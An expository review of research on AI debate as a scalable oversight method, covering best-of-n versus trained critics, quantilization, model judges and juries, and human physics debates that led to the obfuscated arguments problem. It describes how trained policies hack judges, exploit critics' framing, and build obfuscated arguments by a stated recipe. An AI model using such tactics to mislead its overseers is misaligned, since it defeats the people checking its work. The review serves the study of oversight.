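The choice of judge explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. DeepMind's standard judge could often solve the problems itself, so an untrained critic had less to add than it would with a judge that answers in one word. Yet when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason on LiveCodeBench, an unoptimized critic still helped, and an optimized one still added no clear benefit. Arcadia Alignment did not repeat this test on the other two domains.

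A more important difference is that best-of-n carries nothing over from one question to the next. Suppose the proposer has a trick that always fools both the frozen critic and the judge, and it uses the trick in one answer out of 1,000. Best-of-10 will select an answer with the trick on about 1 percent of questions, and that share never grows because each question starts from the same unchanged model. With 50 samples per question, the trick would still appear on only about 5 percent of questions, so an experiment with 28 questions could easily miss it.

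In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewarding a trick on one question makes it more common on all of them. The imaginary endorsements in DeepMind's single-player runs spread this way. A frozen critic would respond to such a trick the same way each time, while a critic in training could learn to expose it. Training the critic may therefore matter most after a trick has spread, which cannot happen in best-of-n. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot reveal universal judge hacking of this kind.

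This weakens the argument for using best-of-n to screen debate protocols. The researchers argue that a protocol has to succeed under best-of-n to succeed under reinforcement learning, though success under best-of-n doesn't guarantee it. That seems reasonable for adding a critic, but it may be false for optimizing the critic, because the benefit could depend on exploits that only training can spread. A developer who screened protocols this way might discard critic training because it had no effect, then find that the trained proposer had learned to get past a fixed critic.

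The same difference could hide the drawbacks of training the critic. Wells and colleagues saw harsh condemnations become routine only over many training steps. A best-of-10 critic can select such a critique if one is in the pool, but it cannot keep making that style more common, as training can. Arcadia's optimized critic therefore had little chance to become either much better or much more dishonest.

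Training both sides can work in other settings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Accuracy did not improve when models were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Because both debaters were trained, the experiment does not show whether accuracy would also have improved with one of them frozen.

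A direct test would use reinforcement learning to train a proposer on the same problems against three critics: one that trains with it, one that is frozen, and one that is frozen but shows the judge several critiques at a time, with the scores averaged. The third critic matters because DeepMind's proposer normally faced one critique per solution, while Arcadia's faced 50. If the averaging helped, a frozen critic that gives more critiques per solution might recover part of the benefit of training the critic.

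### Limiting how hard the players optimize

By the same arithmetic, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was in the original model, so a rare exploit stays rare. Quantilization sets this kind of limit directly. It picks at random from the top-ranked share q of the options, such as the top 10 percent, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened best-of-n, in which a parameter controls how strongly selection favours high scores. The strongest selection is best when the reward model is accurate, but an intermediate strength is best when it is imperfect.

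Researchers have since applied quantilization to a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment. They divided each image into 36 cells and trained a small neural network to classify it from four cells chosen at random. They froze this network and used it as the judge. In consultancy, a single player, the proposer, names a class and picks the four cells that best support it. In debate, an opponent picks half of the cells to lower the judge's confidence in that class. Both players could search every choice, so the researchers could vary the players' strength from random to perfect play and measure how often the proposer named the right class.

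| Images | Random cells, judge's scores averaged | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength (four turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, harder version | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing, harder version | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Across all six image sets, consultancy lost 3 to 23 percentage points as its player grew stronger, while debate stayed within about 4 points of its starting level. An opponent therefore protected a frozen judge from a perfect optimizer, by a wide margin on some sets. A stronger opponent also made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on nearly every set, which slightly supports optimizing the critic.

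But averaging the judge's scores over random cells worked almost as well. On the ordinary digits, the judge was right 60.6 percent of the time when it saw one random set of four cells, and 93.5 percent of the time when the researchers averaged its scores over all 58,905 sets. Even at its best strength, debate beat this average by less than 3 percentage points on every image set. The researchers conclude that the opponent mostly kept the proposer away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. Limiting the proposer's optimization worked nearly as well without an opponent. As in the follow-up to Arcadia's experiment, most of the benefit came from averaging over ordinary evidence.

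The researchers also retrained the judge on the selections that each game produced, using the true labels, and told it which class the proposer had named. The language-model debate studies left this step out. Once the judge had learned how players select evidence, debate had almost no advantage left over consultancy. On the harder clothing images, the best version of debate reached 76.2 percent and consultancy 75.5 percent, while on the ordinary digits consultancy was slightly ahead, at 94.4 percent against 94.1. The players in these runs searched only a sample of the possible choices, so they put less pressure on the judge than perfect players would.

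This remedy suits images unusually well because four random cells often give useful information about a digit. With a long book, four random lines will rarely answer a question about the plot, and averaging thousands of uninformed verdicts could just reproduce the judge's bias. The pixel judge also has no arguments to read, so the opponent cannot help it the way a good critique helps a language model, such as by finding the one input on which a program fails.

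## Whether the critic sees the error and the judge accepts the correction

A counterexample from the critic protects the judge only if it is real and the judge rules correctly on it. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics on the true labels, the critics learned to recognize many wrong answers but made slow progress in getting the judge to reject them. Of two other 2026 studies, one mostly tests whether critics detect errors, and the other mostly tests whether judges accept corrections.

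### How well critics detect errors

In the earliest language experiments, people judged short debates about long stories, and the debates did not improve their answers. In later experiments, debate beat consultancy when the judge could not read the story, but its advantage shrank when the judge could. The debaters therefore probably helped mostly by finding the relevant passages.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the judge see everything the proposer and critic saw. They used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles that Arcadia Alignment used. They tested five pairs of models, with both models in a pair coming from the same developer. The stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The researchers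 did not train any of the models.

The proposer solved the problem, and the critic decided whether to agree. Both then spoke twice, and the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which is the average of two numbers. In the notation used for judge MCC, they are

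F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

Like judge MCC, macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that accepts everything. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Debaters / judge | Judge's accuracy, answer only | Accuracy of critic's own verdict | Judge's accuracy after debate | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) |
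|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) |

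Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters solved more problems than the judge in all five pairs, so a gap in problem-solving ability was not enough for debate to help.

Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61 percent of wrong solutions under consultancy and 33 percent after debate. It accepted about 95 percent of correct solutions both times, so the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions rose from about 34 to 62 percentage points.

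After debate, the judge's accuracy was within 4 points of the critic's in every pair. A developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict instead of the judge's. That works only because this critic, unlike DeepMind's, could agree and had no incentive to lie.

Even these cooperative critics endorsed between 22 and 53 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the pair. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus classify the reasoning in a sample of debates. In at least 85 percent of the missed errors it reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only within it. On a puzzle, for instance, the critic would take the proposer's rule as given and confirm that the proposer had applied it consistently. A policy in training could learn to exploit this by choosing a plausible wrong rule and following it carefully.

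False objections were rarer. Critics objected to 1 to 5 percent of correct answers in four of the pairs and to 16 percent in the pair with the smallest judge. Most of the false objections came from programming problems, where a critic could make a mistake while tracing the code line by line. One critic skipped a line that lowered a counter and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

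### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also tested a version of debate that ended after the critic's first assessment. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.846 with this single critique, 0.833 with the full debate and 0.692 with consultancy. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with the short and full versions on 94 to 99 percent of problems. With the Qwen models, the single critique cost 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 5.9 cents for the full debate.

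Rebuttals seemed more useful in some earlier experiments by DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment, where the critics attacked every solution. A critic that is free to agree probably leaves the proposer with less to rebut. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling answers and leave open whether rebuttals help in training.

### How much of the gain came from a weak baseline

The gain from debate depended heavily on how well the judge did without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The score under debate barely changed, so its gain over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033.

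Simplifying the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's self-defence and to work through its own example. The smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one full debate, it rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, claiming that one line would corrupt the data, although the line above prevented this. Without these instructions, macro-F1 under consultancy rose to 0.774 and the gain from debate fell to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues consider 0.073 the more robust estimate of the gain. With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 0.019, and its confidence interval included zero.

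About half of the original gain for this pair therefore came from a prompt that weakened the baseline. The researchers did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains could shrink too. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format.

### Objections to the metric and the rules

In an online discussion of the results, one reader suspected that macro-F1 favours debate. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, and macro-F1 penalizes judges that give mostly one verdict, so debate could score higher even if both judges were guessing. The researchers acknowledged that the metric depends on how often a judge accepts. They calculated that, at the acceptance rates observed for the larger Qwen pair, guessing judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about 0.01 against an actual gain of 0.14. They also recalculated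 the results with Youden's J, which equals the acceptance gap and is zero for any judge that guesses. It still showed a significant benefit wherever debate had helped, which answers the objection.

The same reader argued that a critic that can agree is closer to a grader than to an opponent, and that research on supervising strong models needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with consultancy fair, and planned to train models under both zero-sum rules and a mixed scheme. In the mixed scheme, players compete for reward when they disagree, earn nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. Without an answer key, that penalty depends on the judge noticing an error that neither player has pointed out.

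The second objection is more serious. The experiment shows that a strong, cooperative checker can inform a weaker judge, but it provides little evidence about a critic that benefits from misleading the judge. None of the models had any training during which they could have discovered the judge's weaknesses.

Another reader noted that the critic and judge in every pair came from a single developer, so they might miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test mixed pairs.

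### Judges that did not check

Elasky and colleagues think the critic's advantage helps only if the judge also checks the critic's claims. In the three pairs that benefited, Claude Opus found signs of independent checking in 78 to 100 percent of the judge's correct verdicts. For the gpt-oss judge, that share was 82 percent under consultancy but only 31 percent after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, it fell from 67 to 53 percent. No human verified these classifications.

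In one programming problem, the gpt-oss judge dismissed a correct objection after misreading the program. The program had to count the points to block on a grid for a given number n, and it failed when n was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The critic named this case, though it misstated the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case and printed 1. The code contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program and reported 99 percent confidence.

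A judge can also check too little when the critic is wrong. In a later update, the researchers reported that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it gets right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's verdict, although part of the drop must reflect harder problems. This seems to conflict with the high rates of independent checking, but a judge can write out a calculation and still reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

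The five pairs cannot show which condition matters more, because both failed in the same two pairs. Testing separately whether the judge accepts the correction requires debates in which someone always argues for the truth.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates of this kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, it argued for only one statement, which was true in some sessions and false in others, and the judge could ask it questions.

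The judges were English speakers recruited online, who made 507 judgments across five experiments. Each judge first chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose between the statements again. The debaters did not know what the judges believed. The researchers aimed for about equal numbers of judges with correct and mistaken general beliefs, and randomly dropped some responses where one group was too large. The counts in the last two columns are derived from the published percentages.

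| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Consultants moved judges toward truth and falsehood about equally, and the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 even though their accuracy did not improve. Debate corrected about a third of the judges who started wrong and misled about a tenth of those who started right. This is the study's best evidence that true arguments had an advantage.

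The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is less impressive. With 92 judges, the 95 percent interval is roughly 47 to 67 percent, so these judges may have ended up no better than a coin toss. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, and the debate group had started 10 points lower, which left more errors to correct. Among judges with a mistaken general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading a good case for the true one.

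### Model judges

Models started with much higher accuracy because they had already learned most of the facts. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although that drop was not statistically significant. These strong models had so little room to improve that they could not show much benefit. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which means debate led it to change many correct answers to wrong ones.

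To get judges that were wrong more often, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief.

| Judge told to hold the false belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of these judges moved further from the truth even though one debater was arguing for it. However, the prompt asked them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which makes the comparison with people, who held their beliefs sincerely, hard to interpret.

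The paper's title is also broader than its results, because GPT-5.2 improved when it had no assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when they had one. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is noticeably weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

### Juries

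Adding judges could help if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues grouped human judges who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3 percent.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the difference between juries and single judges. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

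3p² − 2p³.

This gives about 62 percent when p is 0.58. When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy, and p = 0.44 gives 41 percent. Juries in which most members started with a mistaken general belief were right 41.7 percent of the time after debate. A jury therefore averages out individual mistakes but reinforces a mistake that most of its members share, and training would reward a policy for finding such shared mistakes.

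Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion among models sometimes did harm. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In three-member panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7 percent of the time and adopted it 25.8 percent of the time, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone. Enlarging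 a panel from three to seven members did not reliably improve results.

### A policy paid to fool its judge

The debaters in both studies tried to persuade the judge, but neither study optimized them against it. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers trained a policy that earned extra reward for fooling its judge, which they call an overseer. They reasoned that a protocol that withstands deliberate hacking would probably withstand accidental hacking too.

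The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy, a small Llama 2 model, saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed, at most 6.

The judges were short programs with built-in flaws. A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words. A biased judge looked at all four but halved the similarity of two, making them seem harmless. The researchers trained the policy against the judge alone, with consultancy, and with a critic. In consultancy, the policy also listed the good words it was aiming for, and the judge decided whether the guesser would pick them all. The critic, a second model also being trained, could claim that the guesser would pick a particular bad word before one of those targets.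 The judge then only had to check that claim.

The policy's extra reward grew with the difference between the flawed judge's score and a flawless reference judge's score, and was zero when the two scores matched. Each cell below gives the true score without this incentive, then with it.

| Judge's flaw | Judge alone | Consultancy | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
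| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

When the policy trained against the negligent judge alone, it gave much worse clues once it had an incentive to cheat, but the judge's score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. A critic almost completely prevented this by flagging bad words that the judge would have ignored. It protected less against bias, because the biased judge considered the flagged words but still misjudged them. With a critic, the negligent judge's verdicts were right 91 percent of the time, but the biased judge's were right only 65 percent of the time when the policy had an incentive to cheat.

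Even that result understates the problem, because the trained policy was apparently too weak an optimizer to exploit the judge's bias fully. The researchers also replaced the policy with a search program that sampled clues and chose the one with the highest reward. With the incentive to cheat and a biased judge, which could not recognize the error when it saw it, the true score fell to 1.16, the same as without a critic. The critic did make up completely for a negligent judge, which failed to look for the error, and kept the true score at 3.07, against 1.12 for that judge alone.

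The game also left out the way Wells and colleagues' critic had hacked its judge. A reader pointed out that false critiques could not succeed in the game because the judge checked each one by comparing similarities. The researchers replied that the biased judge covered this case. But its bias only made bad words seem less dangerous, which could lead it to dismiss a true critique but hardly ever to believe a false one. The game also gave only the policy, not the critic, an incentive to cheat.

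## Human debates with cross-examination and the obfuscated arguments problem

The critic in the Codenames experiment only had to pick out one bad word from four. In a long argument, a critic can know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which step fails. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, in debates where people stood in for AI models. *Writeup*, an early 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how they revised the rules to defeat one dishonest tactic after another. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes a tactic they could not defeat.

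### Debates about physics

If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. The team looked for rules that would let laypeople judge experts reliably, since similar rules might work for training models that know more than their judges. In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most 10 minutes with the transcript.

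The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.)

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and Mechanical Turk workers judged them. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. The team then gave up on large samples and held most debates internally, looking for dishonest tactics and changing the rules to block them. This exposed weaknesses quickly, but neither post reports how often judges were right under the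 final rules.

The simplest tactic was evasion. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question to regain control. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

Dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked these claims seemed to do worse than one who presented a positive case. The team therefore had both sides present a case and attack the other's, moving simultaneously. Elasky and colleagues' model critics later had a similar weakness when they checked solutions only within the proposer's framing.

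### Recursion

To keep the dishonest debater from changing the subject, the team made the debates recursive, so that each round is about one disputed piece of the round before. A round goes as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each gives two to four supporting subclaims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument. An objection can target a subclaim or the inference from the subclaims to the conclusion.
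3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, which follows the same steps.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a set depth. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A false claim must rest on a false subclaim or on a faulty inference. An honest debater who knows where the fault is can therefore steer the debate toward an error small enough for the judge to see. The team's worked example is a small version of the prime-counting game. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. They next debate whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and finally whether there are two "between 5 and 10" or one.

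The team had to revise these rules further. When the debater who chose what to dispute next was picked at random, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose.

Rewarding debaters only for winning also encouraged overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. If an honest debater says 98 percent and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent, the dishonest one looks better 98 times out of 100. The team fixed this with a logarithmic score. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 lower when it is false, so honesty earns a higher score on average.

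### Cross-examination

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim can have several meanings once it is separated from its context. For example, the range "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, it contains two primes, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, so the total of five is wrong. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime. A debater who never commits to either meaning can use the first to defend the count of two and the second to defend the total.

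Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one meaning of an ambiguous statement. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has not seen the later rounds, so it can't tailor its answer to protect the part of the argument under attack. The opponent can then attack whichever part fails under the meaning the copy gives.

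In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. If it refers to the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean the water spills. If it refers to both, the displacement doesn't increase. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal.

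The copy could also try to be unpredictable. The rules let the opponent ask fresh copies the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show. If the copies give each of two meanings half the time, the opponent has a 99.8 percent chance of getting both within ten answers. If they give one of the meanings only 10 percent of the time, the chance is still 65 percent.

The method works best when both debaters are copies of one model, because the honest debater can then predict how the other will answer. But Barnes and colleagues worried that the method could make training unstable, because each debater would have to be unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model.

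Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates could only approximate this. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could restart the debate from the original statement with that answer held fixed. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep restarting. In another version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question, which gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

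Cross-examination addressed shifting definitions and refusals to take a position, and the team found it promising in several practical examples. It also extended the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. However, both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw.

### A flaw that neither side could find

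One of the team's debates was about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes played both sides. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which should make its water squirt farther. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

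Cross-examination exposes debaters who change their story, so it doesn't help here. A saved copy of the dishonest debater would give the same answer about each step every time, because it considers each step plausible. If the opponent asked which step was wrong, the copy could truthfully say that it didn't know.

The honest side could have relied on the perpetual motion argument, which may be simpler and more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, whereas recursion was meant to let the judge decide one small claim.

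Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments on purpose. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that seems about 50 percent likely to be true, then argues for two subclaims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these subclaims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can divide each subclaim in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50 percent likely. Two rounds produce four subclaims and ten produce 1,024, but only one is false. In the physics debates, people did this less formally, by repeatedly choosing relevant subclaims that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong.

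### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and the critic can only guess which. If the critic disputes one step, it finds the flaw 1 percent of the time. Even if the judge evaluates every step correctly, the false argument wins 99 percent of debates. A valid argument wins every debate, so the acceptance gap is only 0.01.

The critic would have to dispute 50 different steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. If the critic guesses afresh in each separate debate, it takes 69 debates. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate human judgment could check every step.

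A small error rate in the judge makes the false argument even harder to distinguish from a valid one. If the judge gets 2 percent of single steps wrong, a valid argument loses 2 percent of debates and the false one loses about 3 percent. Two thirds of the critic's wins against the false argument then come from the judge's mistakes.

Partial knowledge can help the critic a lot. Finding one flawed step among 128 takes seven rounds if each round halves the argument. A critic who guesses at every round reaches the flaw 0.8 percent of the time. A critic who picks the correct half 80 percent of the time reaches it in 21 percent of debates, and one who does so 90 percent of the time reaches it in 48 percent. Obfuscation therefore depends on leaving the critic almost no clue at each split. In Barnes and Christiano's physics examples, it was unclear at all the early splits which half contained the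 mistake.

### Why the judge cannot distrust long arguments

If the judge rejected every long argument that the critic doubts, it would also reject valid ones, which can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano also drew up honest arguments about physics. Two of these had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any one of many parts could have undermined the conclusion. At the most detailed level, the two sides often disagreed only slightly. The largest gap was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence in a statement, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure to favour the honest side.

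An honest expert may reach the answer through much shorter reasoning, using concepts and instincts learned from many similar problems. A layperson can't check those instincts, so the expert has to build a longer argument from simpler steps. That argument may differ from the reasoning that convinced the expert, so an artificial structure doesn't prove that the expert is dishonest.

A dishonest critic can also attack a valid argument by saying there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees a complicated argument and a critic who can't locate the alleged flaw, just as in an obfuscated debate. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge requires the critic to locate the flaw, but if the judge accepts the critic's doubts, valid arguments lose and debate works only for arguments that are short or robust. Rejecting valid arguments is probably the safer mistake, and prover-estimator debate, a protocol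 designed in response to this problem, reflects a similar choice.

The judge has to decide whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors are secret. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by using a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because knowing that would make it possible to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn that factors are very hard to find and so give little weight to the honest debater's failure to find one. In the physics debates, they knew of no comparable way to warn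 the judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, suggests testing the proposer with a planted problem. In the factoring case, the critic multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the result. If the copy wrongly claims that a range contains no factor, the debate can move to this planted problem, where the critic can prove the claim false. This resembles cross-examination, but it tests whether the proposer can solve problems of this kind rather than whether its story is consistent. The test works only if the critic can create problems with known answers that the proposer can't tell from the real ones. The post gives examples from cryptography where this seems infeasible, and planting a convincing physics problem could be harder still.

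A reader of the December 2020 post suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert might find it hard to justify their suspicion to a judge. The suspicion could rest on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach is messier than another.

### Whether such arguments exist

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. This is decent evidence that skilled people can produce arguments whose flaws are hard for similarly skilled people to find. It is weaker evidence that nobody could feasibly find the flaws, because the team had not systematically tested the arguments on outside experts. The honest debaters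 may also have missed stronger arguments for the right answers.

The factoring example makes a stronger case, because anyone who could reliably locate the false claim could factor numbers that cryptographers believe are infeasible to factor. The 2024 post shows more generally that recursion fails when the debaters cannot answer the subquestions an argument raises. In the worst case, the critic has to check every step. Neither result shows how often debates on ordinary questions fail this way.

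In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader suspected that obfuscated arguments might often be hard to build, because the liar has to spread a small chance of error over many steps without creating an obvious contradiction. Another participant thought that weaker versions were common, such as when a debater gives the best answer found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Giving the critic more computing time could solve many of those cases.

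Other human debates failed for more ordinary reasons. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) classified the debates in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38 percent the judge missed a clear argument. The debates were about stories that the debaters could read and quote, so an honest debater could usually point to something the judge could check. They therefore provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning in an unfamiliar subject.

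### Whether training would find them

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates, and conclude that training is likely to lead to it in some settings. The pipe debate supports the first point, since the problem came up before the team had a method for producing it. It is weaker evidence for the second, because people can work out why a tactic succeeds and apply it to a new question, while a policy in training can only be rewarded for obfuscated arguments that it already sometimes produces.

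Training could produce obfuscated arguments even if the policy never plans to hide a flaw. If a false argument has one wrong step and the critic can only guess which it is, the proposer wins 80 percent of debates with 5 steps, 95 percent with 20 and 99 percent with 100. Each extra step slightly increases the expected reward, so training could make false arguments longer and harder to check. Valid arguments would still earn the most, so the risk is greatest on hard questions, where the policy seldom finds one. A fixed judge is also easiest to exploit on those questions.

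The human debates could make this risk look smaller than it is. Barnes told a reader that obfuscation might be a strategy models could use but people aren't naturally good at. In an interview with Filan (2021), she said she did not expect strong assurance that rules that had worked for people would be safe for training powerful AI systems. She hoped for principled arguments that the rules excluded whole classes of dishonest strategies.

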